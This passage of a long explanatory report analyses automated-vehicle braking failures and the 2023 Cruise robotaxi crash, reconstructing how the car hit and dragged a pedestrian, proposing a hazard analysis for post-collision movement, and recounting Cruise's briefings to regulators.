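The first cause shows that braking is not always the cautious choice. If the danger is a cyclist approaching quickly from behind, braking makes a collision more likely. The simple rule above assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but braking unnecessarily is much more dangerous with a cyclist a few feet behind than on an empty road. A car with sensors all round can take this into account if it predicts the traffic behind it well.

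Cruise did not agree with NHTSA's conclusion and said it filed the recall to resolve the investigation. It had identified eight collisions that might be related. It had also shown NHTSA data that it believed proved its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. The recall report gives no rates for either, so a reader cannot check the comparison. A low overall rate also would not settle whether the software had a fault that engineers could fix. Cruise said they had largely fixed it through software updates during 2023 and while its fleet was off the road. NHTSA cited data showing fewer hard-braking incidents after the updates when it closed the case.

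### Phantom braking with a driver present

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows sharply with nothing in its way. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into complaints about it, covering 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The complaints were about driver assistance, including adaptive cruise control and Tesla's Autopilot, not the separate emergency braking system. Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows across the road.

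NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counts 25,900 incidents and no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes. NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, but said it had not ruled out a defect. Tesla had updated the software in early 2022, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

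Some of the complaint and field data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing radar would be expected to increase false alarms, because a shadow can look like an obstacle to a camera but not to a radar, so comparing the two gives the car a nearly independent second check. However, NHTSA did not find that removing the radar caused the braking, and the later fall in reports suggests that better software can make up for much of the loss.

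False alarms have done more harm in trucks. Since May 2023, NHTSA has been investigating emergency braking in Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, after reports that the system could mistake an object for a hazard and stop the truck unexpectedly. When the agency began a more detailed engineering analysis, it had reports of 347 incidents, including 24 crashes, 13 incidents with injuries and one with a death. It has also intensified an investigation of Honda's Insight and Passport over crashes with injuries, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*.

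These counts depend on who chose to report what, so they can't establish how much more dangerous a false alarm is in a Daimler truck than in a Tesla. But how hard the vehicles braked probably explains part of the difference. Losing 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of the range that Tesla drivers reported, means decelerating at about 3.4 m/s², half of Uber's limit. The driver behind has more time to respond to that than to a truck making an emergency stop.

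The Tesla drivers could also override the mistake. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator when it brakes for a shadow, or to press the brake when it fails to detect a pedestrian. Both errors are therefore more dangerous, and a developer cannot solve the problem by raising or lowering the threshold. A June 2026 NHTSA proposal would apply the federal brake standard differently to vehicles with and without manual driving controls. In a car without those controls, even a passenger who saw the mistake could not correct it from the driver's seat.

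### The federal test for false alarms

The United States has adopted an emergency braking standard that covers both errors, but it is not yet in force. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. In the pedestrian tests, the car must avoid touching a dummy that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, sometimes in the dark.

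There are only two tests for false alarms, both at 50 mph in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the type used to cover holes in roadworks. In the other, it drives through a gap of about 15 feet between two parked cars. The car fails either test if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. These tests would catch a crude system that brakes for any large piece of metal. But a car could pass both and still have a serious problem with false alarms, such as braking for shadows or for a cyclist close behind, which were the problems at Tesla and Cruise.

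The pedestrian tests also don't include a crossing like Herzberg's, so a manufacturer would not have to demonstrate a successful stop in her situation. She crossed from the left, at night, in front of a car travelling at more than 43 mph. The standard tests crossings from the left only in daylight, and crossings from either side only up to 37 mph, although it requires the system to work at speeds up to 45 mph.

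Another provision allows manufacturers to have emergency braking switch off when a different vehicle system is active and would interfere with it. The provision does not mention automated driving systems, but Uber and Volvo gave a similar reason for switching off City Safety. It also does not require the other system to brake as effectively as the one it replaces.

The standard is due to apply to most new cars from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that, in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. The extension is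 still a proposal, despite the announcement's title, and the public has 60 days from its formal publication to comment.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially confusing because the government was also trying to speed up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking too. The comparison is only partly fair, because a robotaxi has more sensors than an ordinary car and does not have to share decision-making with a driver, so it may be able to brake earlier with fewer false alarms. But tests on ordinary cars give no evidence that it does, and a developer would have to show this with data from its own vehicles.

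## Could the Cruise car have avoided hitting the pedestrian?

The Cruise car could probably have avoided the woman if it had begun to slow when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Once she landed in its lane, it had almost no time to stop, although braking sooner would have made the impact much less severe. Cruise maintained that the Nissan's driver caused the crash and that its own car could not have avoided her.

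Most of the evidence comes from the engineering firm Exponent, which reconstructed the crash from the car's video and recorded data. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. Koopman later combined the timings scattered through the analysis into a single sequence.

### The seconds before contact

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right lane. The woman was on the far side of the intersection. In the table, "contact" means the moment the Cruise car first touched her.

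| Seconds before contact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 | Slowing for the light | The software identifies the woman as a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| 10 | 0 | The light turns green |
| 7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the far crosswalk, against the signal |
| 5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| 4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
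| 2.0 | About 17.6 | The software drops its track of her |
| 1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.41 | About 19 | The software predicts a collision |
| 0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Contact |

The car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane. Its prediction model correctly forecast that she would be out of the way before it arrived. But oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in the next lane. She appeared to be signalling to that traffic and did not look towards the Nissan.

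Koopman argues that the Cruise car may have broken California law by accelerating towards the pedestrian. Drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so the law does not always require them to slow down. The car did move slightly to the right within its lane 4.6 seconds before contact, possibly to give her more room. The police cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and concluded that the driver was most at fault.

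Whether or not it was legal, the extra speed left the car less room to stop. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, its speed when the pedestrian left its lane, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts it about 13 metres away when she landed, twice the actual distance. It would then have stopped several metres short of her, even if it had reacted no faster than it did.

### A collision between two other road users

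The software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan and checked whether either would conflict with the Cruise car's path. Exponent found that it never considered whether the Nissan might hit the woman, even though their predicted paths were consistent with that from 4.8 seconds before contact. The software therefore had the information it needed to foresee the first collision almost two seconds before it happened.

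A developer might leave this check out mainly because of false alarms. People and cars on a busy street often follow paths that would meet if nobody slowed down, but usually somebody does. The Nissan's driver still had time to brake when its path first conflicted with the pedestrian's. The check also needs more computation, though a modern computer can handle it easily. With 30 road users nearby, a car needs 30 comparisons to check them all against its own path and 435 to check every pair.

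However, a car can respond to such a warning by easing off the accelerator rather than making an emergency stop. If the warning is false, the car loses only a second or two, so even a modest chance that someone is about to be hit in the next lane would justify slowing down.

Cruise's staff, by contrast, prepared the day after the crash to tell federal regulators that nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to speed up and hit the woman so that she flipped over it into the Cruise car's lane. This standard is too demanding, because the software did not need to predict where she would land. It only needed to recognise that a car was about to hit a person in the next lane and that the result would be unpredictable. Koopman (2024) similarly argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that designers who cannot predict where a struck pedestrian will go can still make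 the car slow down to gain time.

### Losing track of the woman

The second failure began after the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Until then, the software had classified and tracked her correctly for more than 35 seconds. Within a second of that impact, it was identifying her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. By then it was also detecting an unknown object that it could not track accurately.

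The woman was harder to recognise while she was on the Nissan's hood and then its roof, because a person in that position looks very different from one walking. She was there for about 1.7 seconds before she tumbled onto the road. Her earlier movement was little help in predicting where she would go, because she had been walking at 2.6 mph and the Nissan was travelling much faster.

But losing sight of a pedestrian isn't evidence that she has gone. The software could have recorded that she was somewhere near the Nissan, and expanded the area where she might be the longer it failed to detect her. The Nissan was about one car length ahead in the next lane, so that area would soon have included part of the Cruise car's lane. Koopman describes the car as behaving as if it had forgotten that a pedestrian was nearby.

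Uber's software had a related flaw in 2018. It discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Both cars' software lost useful information about a person just when her situation became hardest to interpret.

Although the Cruise car's software was not reliably identifying the woman, it detected that something occupied the road ahead and braked for it. This fallback is better than Uber's rule of treating unidentified objects as stationary and often ignoring them, but it can only start once the object is already in the car's path.

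### How early the car had to brake

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman completely if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, allowing for the time the brakes take to respond. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact, so a car that reacted only to her landing would have had to request braking instantly to avoid her.

The software took 0.37 seconds to predict a collision and another 0.16 seconds to command braking, a total delay of 0.53 seconds. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable and links it to the problem of phantom braking.

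Exponent noted that braking during this interval could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much. A rough estimate can be made with a simple model in which the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 7.2 m/s². These values roughly reproduce both Exponent's 0.78-second limit and the car's actual speed at contact. In this model, commanding the brakes as soon as the software predicted the collision lowers the speed at contact from 18.6 mph to about 15 mph. Commanding them 0.2 seconds after the woman landed lowers it to about 11 mph, at which the car has roughly a third of the kinetic energy it had in the actual impact.

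Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) quotes a Cruise statement that its car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". But the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before contact and braked hard afterwards.

The car would have had far more time if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. It was then about 23 metres from the point of contact, and braking steadily at about 1.4 m/s², a fifth of the limit in Uber's software, would have stopped it short of her. Waiting two seconds and then braking hard would also have stopped it in time.

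This makes it puzzling that Exponent concluded in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. By Exponent's own calculation, braking would have prevented contact if it had begun within 2.1 seconds of that impact. The conclusion would make sense if the software needed longer than that to react, but it reacted to her landing in about half a second. Cruise redacted much of the surrounding analysis, which may contain an assumption that explains the discrepancy, but as published, the calculation is stronger evidence than the conclusion.

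### Would a human driver have done better?

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman. It drew on research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and allowed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, slightly more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts.

Adding the times this way is too pessimistic, because a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. By Exponent's stopping calculation, a driver with similar brakes had to start braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact. Someone at the fast end of the range could therefore just have stopped in time, but most of the range would have been too slow. Exponent's conclusion that a typical driver would not have avoided the pedestrian is plausible, but its figures overstate the margin.

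Exponent said that surprise, headlight glare and the pillar beside the windscreen could make a driver miss or misjudge the first impact. These matter much less for the Cruise car, which had cameras and lidar covering the scene and was tracking both the woman and the Nissan when they collided. One of its cameras recorded the impact. The car detected the collision, but its software did not use that information.

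Koopman objects that the analysis keeps changing the standard it judges the car by. When the car accelerates towards the woman, the analysis treats it as a highly capable machine that can safely rely on its prediction. When the car fails to foresee the first collision or loses track of her, the analysis makes allowances for immature technology. When the car brakes too late, the analysis compares it with a human, who could not have reacted in time either, although a computer could.

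Comparing the car with a human driver is still useful. If most competent drivers would also have hit the woman, replacing one of them with a Cruise car did not clearly make this first collision more likely. But developers often argue that automated cars will be safer because they detect more and react faster than people, and Cruise's stated mission was to make its cars "better than human". A crash in which the car had detected everything it needed to and still reacted too late is evidence against that argument, even if a human driver would have done no better.

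The comparison with a human driver also depends on the moment at which it starts. A driver has little chance of responding to a person who lands on the road less than a second ahead, but could have noticed a pedestrian stranded between lanes four seconds earlier. In the week of the crash, Axios quoted Koopman as saying that a reasonable driver would slow down after seeing something very bad happen on the road. John Krafcik, the former chief executive of Cruise's competitor Waymo, said a car needs to predict the behaviour of everything it could come into contact with. Jennifer Dukarski, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, replied in effect that no one programs cars "to anticipate a human projectile".

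### Rare events and other people's mistakes

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. That is a short distance for judging severe events, since road deaths are usually counted per 100 million miles. An event can also be rare in its exact details but belong to a common type. Another pedestrian is unlikely to be thrown over a Nissan at that intersection, but drivers regularly hit pedestrians, and Koopman calls it "quite foreseeable" that some will end up in another lane.

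The law firm wrote that the crash would not have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true, but argues that if the woman had noticed the Nissan coming, she might have run back across the Cruise car's lane to the sidewalk. The Cruise car would then have faced a similar emergency without anyone having hit her. A safety argument for driving in a city has to cover other people's mistakes, because they are a normal part of traffic.

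In January 2024 Cruise wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman. Its summary of Exponent's findings omitted the 0.78-second calculation and Exponent's conclusion that the car's failure to anticipate her entering its lane contributed to the crash.

The analysis warrants caution because Cruise paid for it and supplied the data. Stanford CIS (2024) described it as heavily redacted and Exponent as known for working with defendants. Cruise redacted the direction in which the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. This could be important because Koopman suggests she may have been heading back towards the Cruise car's lane, which would have given the software a more direct reason to slow down. But bias in Cruise's favour would not explain the findings that count against the car, including the 0.78-second limit, so these are probably the most reliable.

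The federal regulator, NHTSA, never determined whether the car should have been more careful. Two weeks after the crash, it opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, and found that the Cruise car had taken avoiding action in all five. Acting far too late, as this car did, also counts as avoiding action. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating and recalled its software. The recall changed how the cars behave after a collision but not how they predict one.

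## Why did the Cruise car drive on with a person underneath?

The car drove on because its software recorded a frontal collision as a side collision, and its rules for that kind of side collision required it to pull over to the edge of the road. The software did not have to locate the woman before the car moved. The car stopped again only because its wheels were slipping, which the software treated as a fault.

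### From contact to final rest

The engineering analysis that Cruise filed gives the times below, counted from the moment the front bumper touched her.

| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her, and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
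| 3.8 | Traction control activates as her body resists the car's movement |
| About 5 | Remote assistance staff have connected |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel fault and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with its left rear tyre on at least one of her legs |

The car first stopped for a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman underneath about 20 feet over the next seven seconds, at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman notes that the pullover maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheels had not slipped.

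Exponent's comparison with a human driver had favoured Cruise on the first collision. On the dragging, however, Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's collision detection software registered a collision when its sensor readings crossed a threshold. It then estimated where on the car the impact had occurred, what the car had hit and how severe the injuries were likely to be. It used these estimates to choose a response.

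The software located the impact using the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. By then the woman was so close that most of her was out of view of the lidar sensors that supplied those positions. They could detect only one raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. But the car had braked a quarter of a second before contact because the driving system had detected something directly ahead. Checking her estimated position against the reason for braking would have exposed the contradiction.

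The software sorted anything the car hit into two groups: vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and other small objects. Anything it could not classify counted as a vulnerable road user. Exponent found that, because of this cautious rule, the car responded as it would have if it had kept classifying the woman as a pedestrian. The rule also means that the car drove off after a collision that its software treated as hitting a person.

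If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. It recorded a side impact instead, which led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the edge of the road before parking. Cruise redacted the tables that matched other collisions to responses, but wrote in its recall report that the car would pull over "in many cases". Even a real side impact would have been a poor reason to move, because someone who falls against the side of a car can land in front of a rear wheel. Cruise may have assumed that a person who hits the side of a car ends up clear of it.

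An accurate map would probably have prevented the pullover. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, as an outermost lane stop requires, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location. Fixing the map would have helped only by coincidence, since the position of a lane edge has nothing to do with whether someone is under the car. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that a car's behaviour after a collision has to be safe despite them.

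### The evidence that someone was there

The woman was largely hidden from the lidar, but a wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs from first contact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman suggests that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car. Such images are rare in ordinary driving, but a developer can stage them with a dummy.

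The car also had evidence from its wheels. The anti-lock brakes activated as the car ran over her, and traction control activated as it pulled against her body. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel was turning differently enough from the others that the software entered a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a detected fault. Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop. Koopman points out that under Cruise's definitions this state meant slowing gradually, and the car took three more seconds to stop. This response probably kept the woman from being dragged farther, but it was designed to handle faults in the car. If she had been lying differently, the wheels might have kept turning evenly and not triggered it.

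The car also requested help from remote assistance staff, sending them a three-second video of the collision within seconds. They connected within about five seconds of the collision, when the car had already been pulling over for about three seconds. According to notes from Cruise's later interviews, one operator could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator to verify this, and the information apparently did not reach Cruise's managers that night.

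The remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car did not wait for them. A safety driver in the car would have felt the impact and could have kept the car still. Safety drivers could also brake before a crash. When Cruise removed them, it had to show in its safety argument that something else would do both jobs.

### The pullover as a hazard

Cruise designed the pullover so that a car could reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) away from moving traffic. The recall report describes the aim as minimising "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. These two goals can conflict, because the fastest way to clear the lane may be the most dangerous for a person on the ground.

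Driving to a minimal risk condition (MRC) can itself be dangerous, so Koopman argues that the car should know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

Cruise's scale of degraded states had a similar weakness. It ranked faults from 1 to 5 by how well the car could still drive. At level 1 the car finished its shift, at level 3 it pulled over to a safe place, and at level 5 it stopped in its lane. This is a reasonable way to respond to a failing sensor. But after the collision in San Francisco, the car could still pull over, and doing so was dangerous because a person was underneath it.

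Cruise seems to have studied where a car should stop after a collision much more closely than what might happen on the way there. Exponent reviewed documents in which Cruise justified its criteria for acceptable pullover areas. Cruise redacted the details, which may also cover the danger to a person in contact with the car. But the car set off almost as soon as it had stopped, before it had located the person it had just hit. Cruise also took more than three weeks after the crash to estimate how often the problem could recur, which suggests it had no earlier estimate.

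### A hazard analysis of moving after contact

A hazard analysis starts with a dangerous event and works out what could cause it, how the system could detect those causes and what would prevent harm. The hazard here is that a car moves while a person is under it, against it or caught on it. A short analysis might begin like this:

| Cause | Ways to detect it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a light or slow contact | Contact sensors, microphones and accelerometers | Treat a person who disappears next to the car as a possible contact |
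| The software puts the impact in the wrong place | Comparison with what the car was braking for, and with wheel data | Stay still after any contact with a person, wherever it occurred |
| The person is in the sensors' blind area | Low cameras, and sensors under the body | Remember the last known position and wait until someone finds the person |
| A map error makes the stopping place seem unsuitable | Comparison with lane markings and kerbs on camera | Never let the map alone trigger movement after a contact |
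| Remote staff order the car to move without a full view | Video of the collision and live views of every side | Require confirmation from someone at the scene if the view is incomplete |

In San Francisco, the car's mistake about where the impact occurred, its blind area and a map error all contributed to the dragging. Fixing any one of them might have prevented it, but only a rule against moving after a collision would have worked whichever error occurred. As a last safeguard, a car that has started to move could stop as soon as it meets unexplained resistance. The Cruise car did something like this by accident four seconds after it set off.

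After a collision, the car should move only if there is positive evidence that everyone is clear of it. If the software was tracking a person before the contact, it should find that person again, away from the car. Failing to detect anyone is not enough, because detection works worst under the car. If the software cannot find the person, remote staff should watch the video of the collision and check the ground around the car.

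The developer would also need evidence that these checks work. It could place dummies under and around the car in many positions, by day and by night, and measure how often the software and the remote staff miss them. It should also measure how often the car stays still unnecessarily, for instance after hitting a plastic crate that the software could not classify. Remote staff could quickly resolve many of these false alarms by looking at the video.

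The earlier rule for deciding when to brake can be adapted to this choice. Let *q* be the probability that a person is under or against the car, *D* the harm from moving in that case, and *W* the cost of waiting. Moving has an expected cost of *qD*, while waiting costs *W* whether or not anyone is there. The car should wait when:

*q* > *W* / *D*

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as briefly blocking a lane, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above 0.1%. The chance is surely far higher for a car that has just hit a presumed pedestrian and does not know where that person is. A short wait also does little harm, and in San Francisco it would have passed the decision to a person within about five seconds.

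### The cost of stopped cars

Robotaxis can cause harm by stopping in the road. Koopman writes that before the crash, San Francisco's emergency responders had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to this criticism, although Exponent gives no reason for it in its published analysis other than reaching a minimal risk condition.

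The problem continued in March 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi picking up a passenger in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Another Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). The summary attributes part of the delay to a remote worker who asked a police officer for identification. Human confirmation can therefore be slow as well as safe, so developers have to train and test their remote staff for emergencies.

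Stoppages can also affect many cars at once. NDTV's *Passengers Stranded In Moving Traffic After Robotaxi Outage In China's Wuhan* reports that the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis halted across the city in 2026, and that some passengers were afraid to get out into moving traffic.

But these reports are about cars that had stopped for reasons other than hitting someone. Cruise reported only one pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so a rule against moving after such a collision would rarely have blocked a lane. When a lane was blocked, emergency crews would often be coming to the car anyway to help the injured person. After the San Francisco crash, emergency crews asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

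The rule needs exceptions for places where staying still is very dangerous. On a highway, a stopped car may cause a second crash at high speed. In November 2026, a Waymo car became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego and reversed through a lowered crossing gate to get off them, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. With a train coming, waiting may do as much harm as moving, and the car might reasonably move even if it has not ruled out that someone is underneath. This exception should require evidence of a specific danger, which the Cruise car did not have on a city street with a 25 mph limit.

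### The recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in the driverless systems of 950 vehicles. The affected versions dated back to October 2021. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the NHTSA form for the recall, describes the defect as one where a car might pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

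Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such collision every two years and about five a year.

The crash gives some reason to suspect that the true rate was towards the upper end of Cruise's range. The chance of at least one such event in the first five million miles is about 39% if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it is one per 100 million. But a single event is weak evidence, especially since Cruise made the estimate because the event had happened. A system with many possible rare failures is likely to have one of them early.

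Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It had installed the update on its supervised test cars and planned to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming service. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe data, Cruise's result is weak evidence about other crashes. The recall report does not explain how the new software determines a car's response. Cruise may have programmed its cars to stay still after any contact with a person, or only made them better at recognising a frontal impact. If it only improved that recognition, a car could still pull over after a side impact with someone who had fallen near its wheels.

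### Later cases

A different software flaw created the same hazard nineteen months after the Cruise crash. In May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit a stationary, empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox in San Francisco and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move and stopped only after completing its turn, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues another software recall for its robotaxis*. It did not touch the rider again, and the rider's injuries were minor.

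Zoox paused its driverless service and recalled the software on 270 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second might fail to detect a person lying at certain positions right next to it. Zoox considered the risk limited to low speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff. But notifying staff does not prevent the car from moving, and Cruise's car had set off before its remote staff connected.

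A recall applies only to the company that files it, so Cruise's recall did not require Zoox to check its cars. The recall's description was also too narrow to cover the Zoox problem, in which a person lay beside a stationary car rather than in front of a moving one. A hazard analysis that started from the car moving after contact would have covered both cases.

The most serious later case was in Zhuzhou, in China's Hunan province, on 6 December 2025. A robotaxi run by Hello, a bike-sharing company also known as Hellobike, hit two pedestrians and trapped one underneath. Footage shows bystanders and police lifting the car to free that person, according to Zhou and Lin in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. Ngo (2025) reported in *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* that both victims went into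 intensive care. Hello had started its trial in the city only weeks earlier, and the city suspended the service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538*.

These accounts do not establish whether the Hello car kept moving after it hit the pedestrians, so the Zhuzhou crash is a confirmed entrapment, but it may not have involved dragging like the Cruise crash. It does show that a car must do more than stop. Rescuers need a quick way to make sure the car will not move while they work, and to get help from someone who can control it.

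Another driver can leave an injured person close to a robotaxi, as the Nissan's driver did in San Francisco. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into the front of a stationary Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The cyclist was seriously injured but not trapped. A robotaxi in that position still has to account for the injured person nearby before it moves.

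After the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese authorities proposed a road safety law with rules for autonomous vehicles and their manufacturers, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026). A law that only penalised blocked roads would push developers to make cars pull over after a collision, as Cruise's did, so rules on clearing traffic need an exception for cars that may have hit someone.

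Waymo's response to a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 was closer to what Koopman recommends. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a child ran out from behind a parked SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The NTSB, which is investigating, reports that a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. In San Francisco, a bystander called 911, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise's staff had done so. But the child in Santa Monica had only minor injuries, so the case doesn't show whether Waymo's software or staff would notice a person trapped under the car.

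## What did Cruise tell regulators, and what followed?

The day after the crash, Cruise briefed city, state and federal officials, but its staff never volunteered that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees had already heard about the dragging. Cruise's staff planned to show officials a video of the whole event and answer questions, but the video played properly at only one of the four meetings. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false record.

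The main source for these events is Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise filed with the CPUC, the state utilities regulator, in January 2024. The law firm conducted 88 interviews and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Most of the times below come from messages and logs, so they are fairly reliable. The firm did not interview any regulators, so accounts of what people said in the meetings depend on the notes and memories of Cruise's own staff and are less reliable.

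### What Cruise knew before the briefings

A contractor who went to the scene that night photographed a trail of blood leading to where the car had stopped. The photographs were on an internal database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but its logs do not record who looked at the photographs. The car's 45-second video of the crash, which shows the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody knew it was ready until 6:28 a.m., because Cruise's system notified staff only after processing all the car's data.

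Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in the company's incident channel at 3:45 a.m. that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood replied, "I believe so." Cruise's crisis team discussed this at 6:00 a.m., and its senior leaders did at 6:45. The two meetings together had 109 individual participants, plus staff in five conference rooms.

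Even so, some of the people who briefed officials said they had not known about the dragging. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he was unaware of it when he went into the DMV meeting. The vice president of global government affairs said the same about her meeting with the mayor's office, although records list her as attending the 6:00 a.m. discussion.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the news coverage. Early reports had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, had a four-second clip made showing only the Nissan hitting the woman. The head of government affairs wanted to show it to regulators first, but two colleagues argued for a longer video. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone showed the clip to regulators. Once the 45-second video was ready, the staff preparing to meet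 NHTSA chose it because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball".

### The briefings on 3 October

| Time | Officials | Video | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transport adviser | Played twice, with connection problems | None |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Kept freezing or going blank | None |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | None |
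| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | Not shown; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered it | None |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Played clearly several times | Officials noticed it and asked |

Quinn Emanuel also gives 9:05 a.m. for the first meeting, but Wood, who took part in it, was preparing for the NHTSA briefing at that time. At the meeting, Wood played the video, and the Cruise staff waited for questions. According to Cruise's vice president, the mayor's adviser noticed that the car moved again but did not ask about the dragging.

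Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's staff wrote answers to likely questions, including why the car had moved after it first stopped. A colleague's notes record Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, calling this the "biggest issue candidly". But at the meeting, the video kept failing because of Wood's home internet connection. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone at Cruise later marked the prepared answer about the car's movement "Not discussed".

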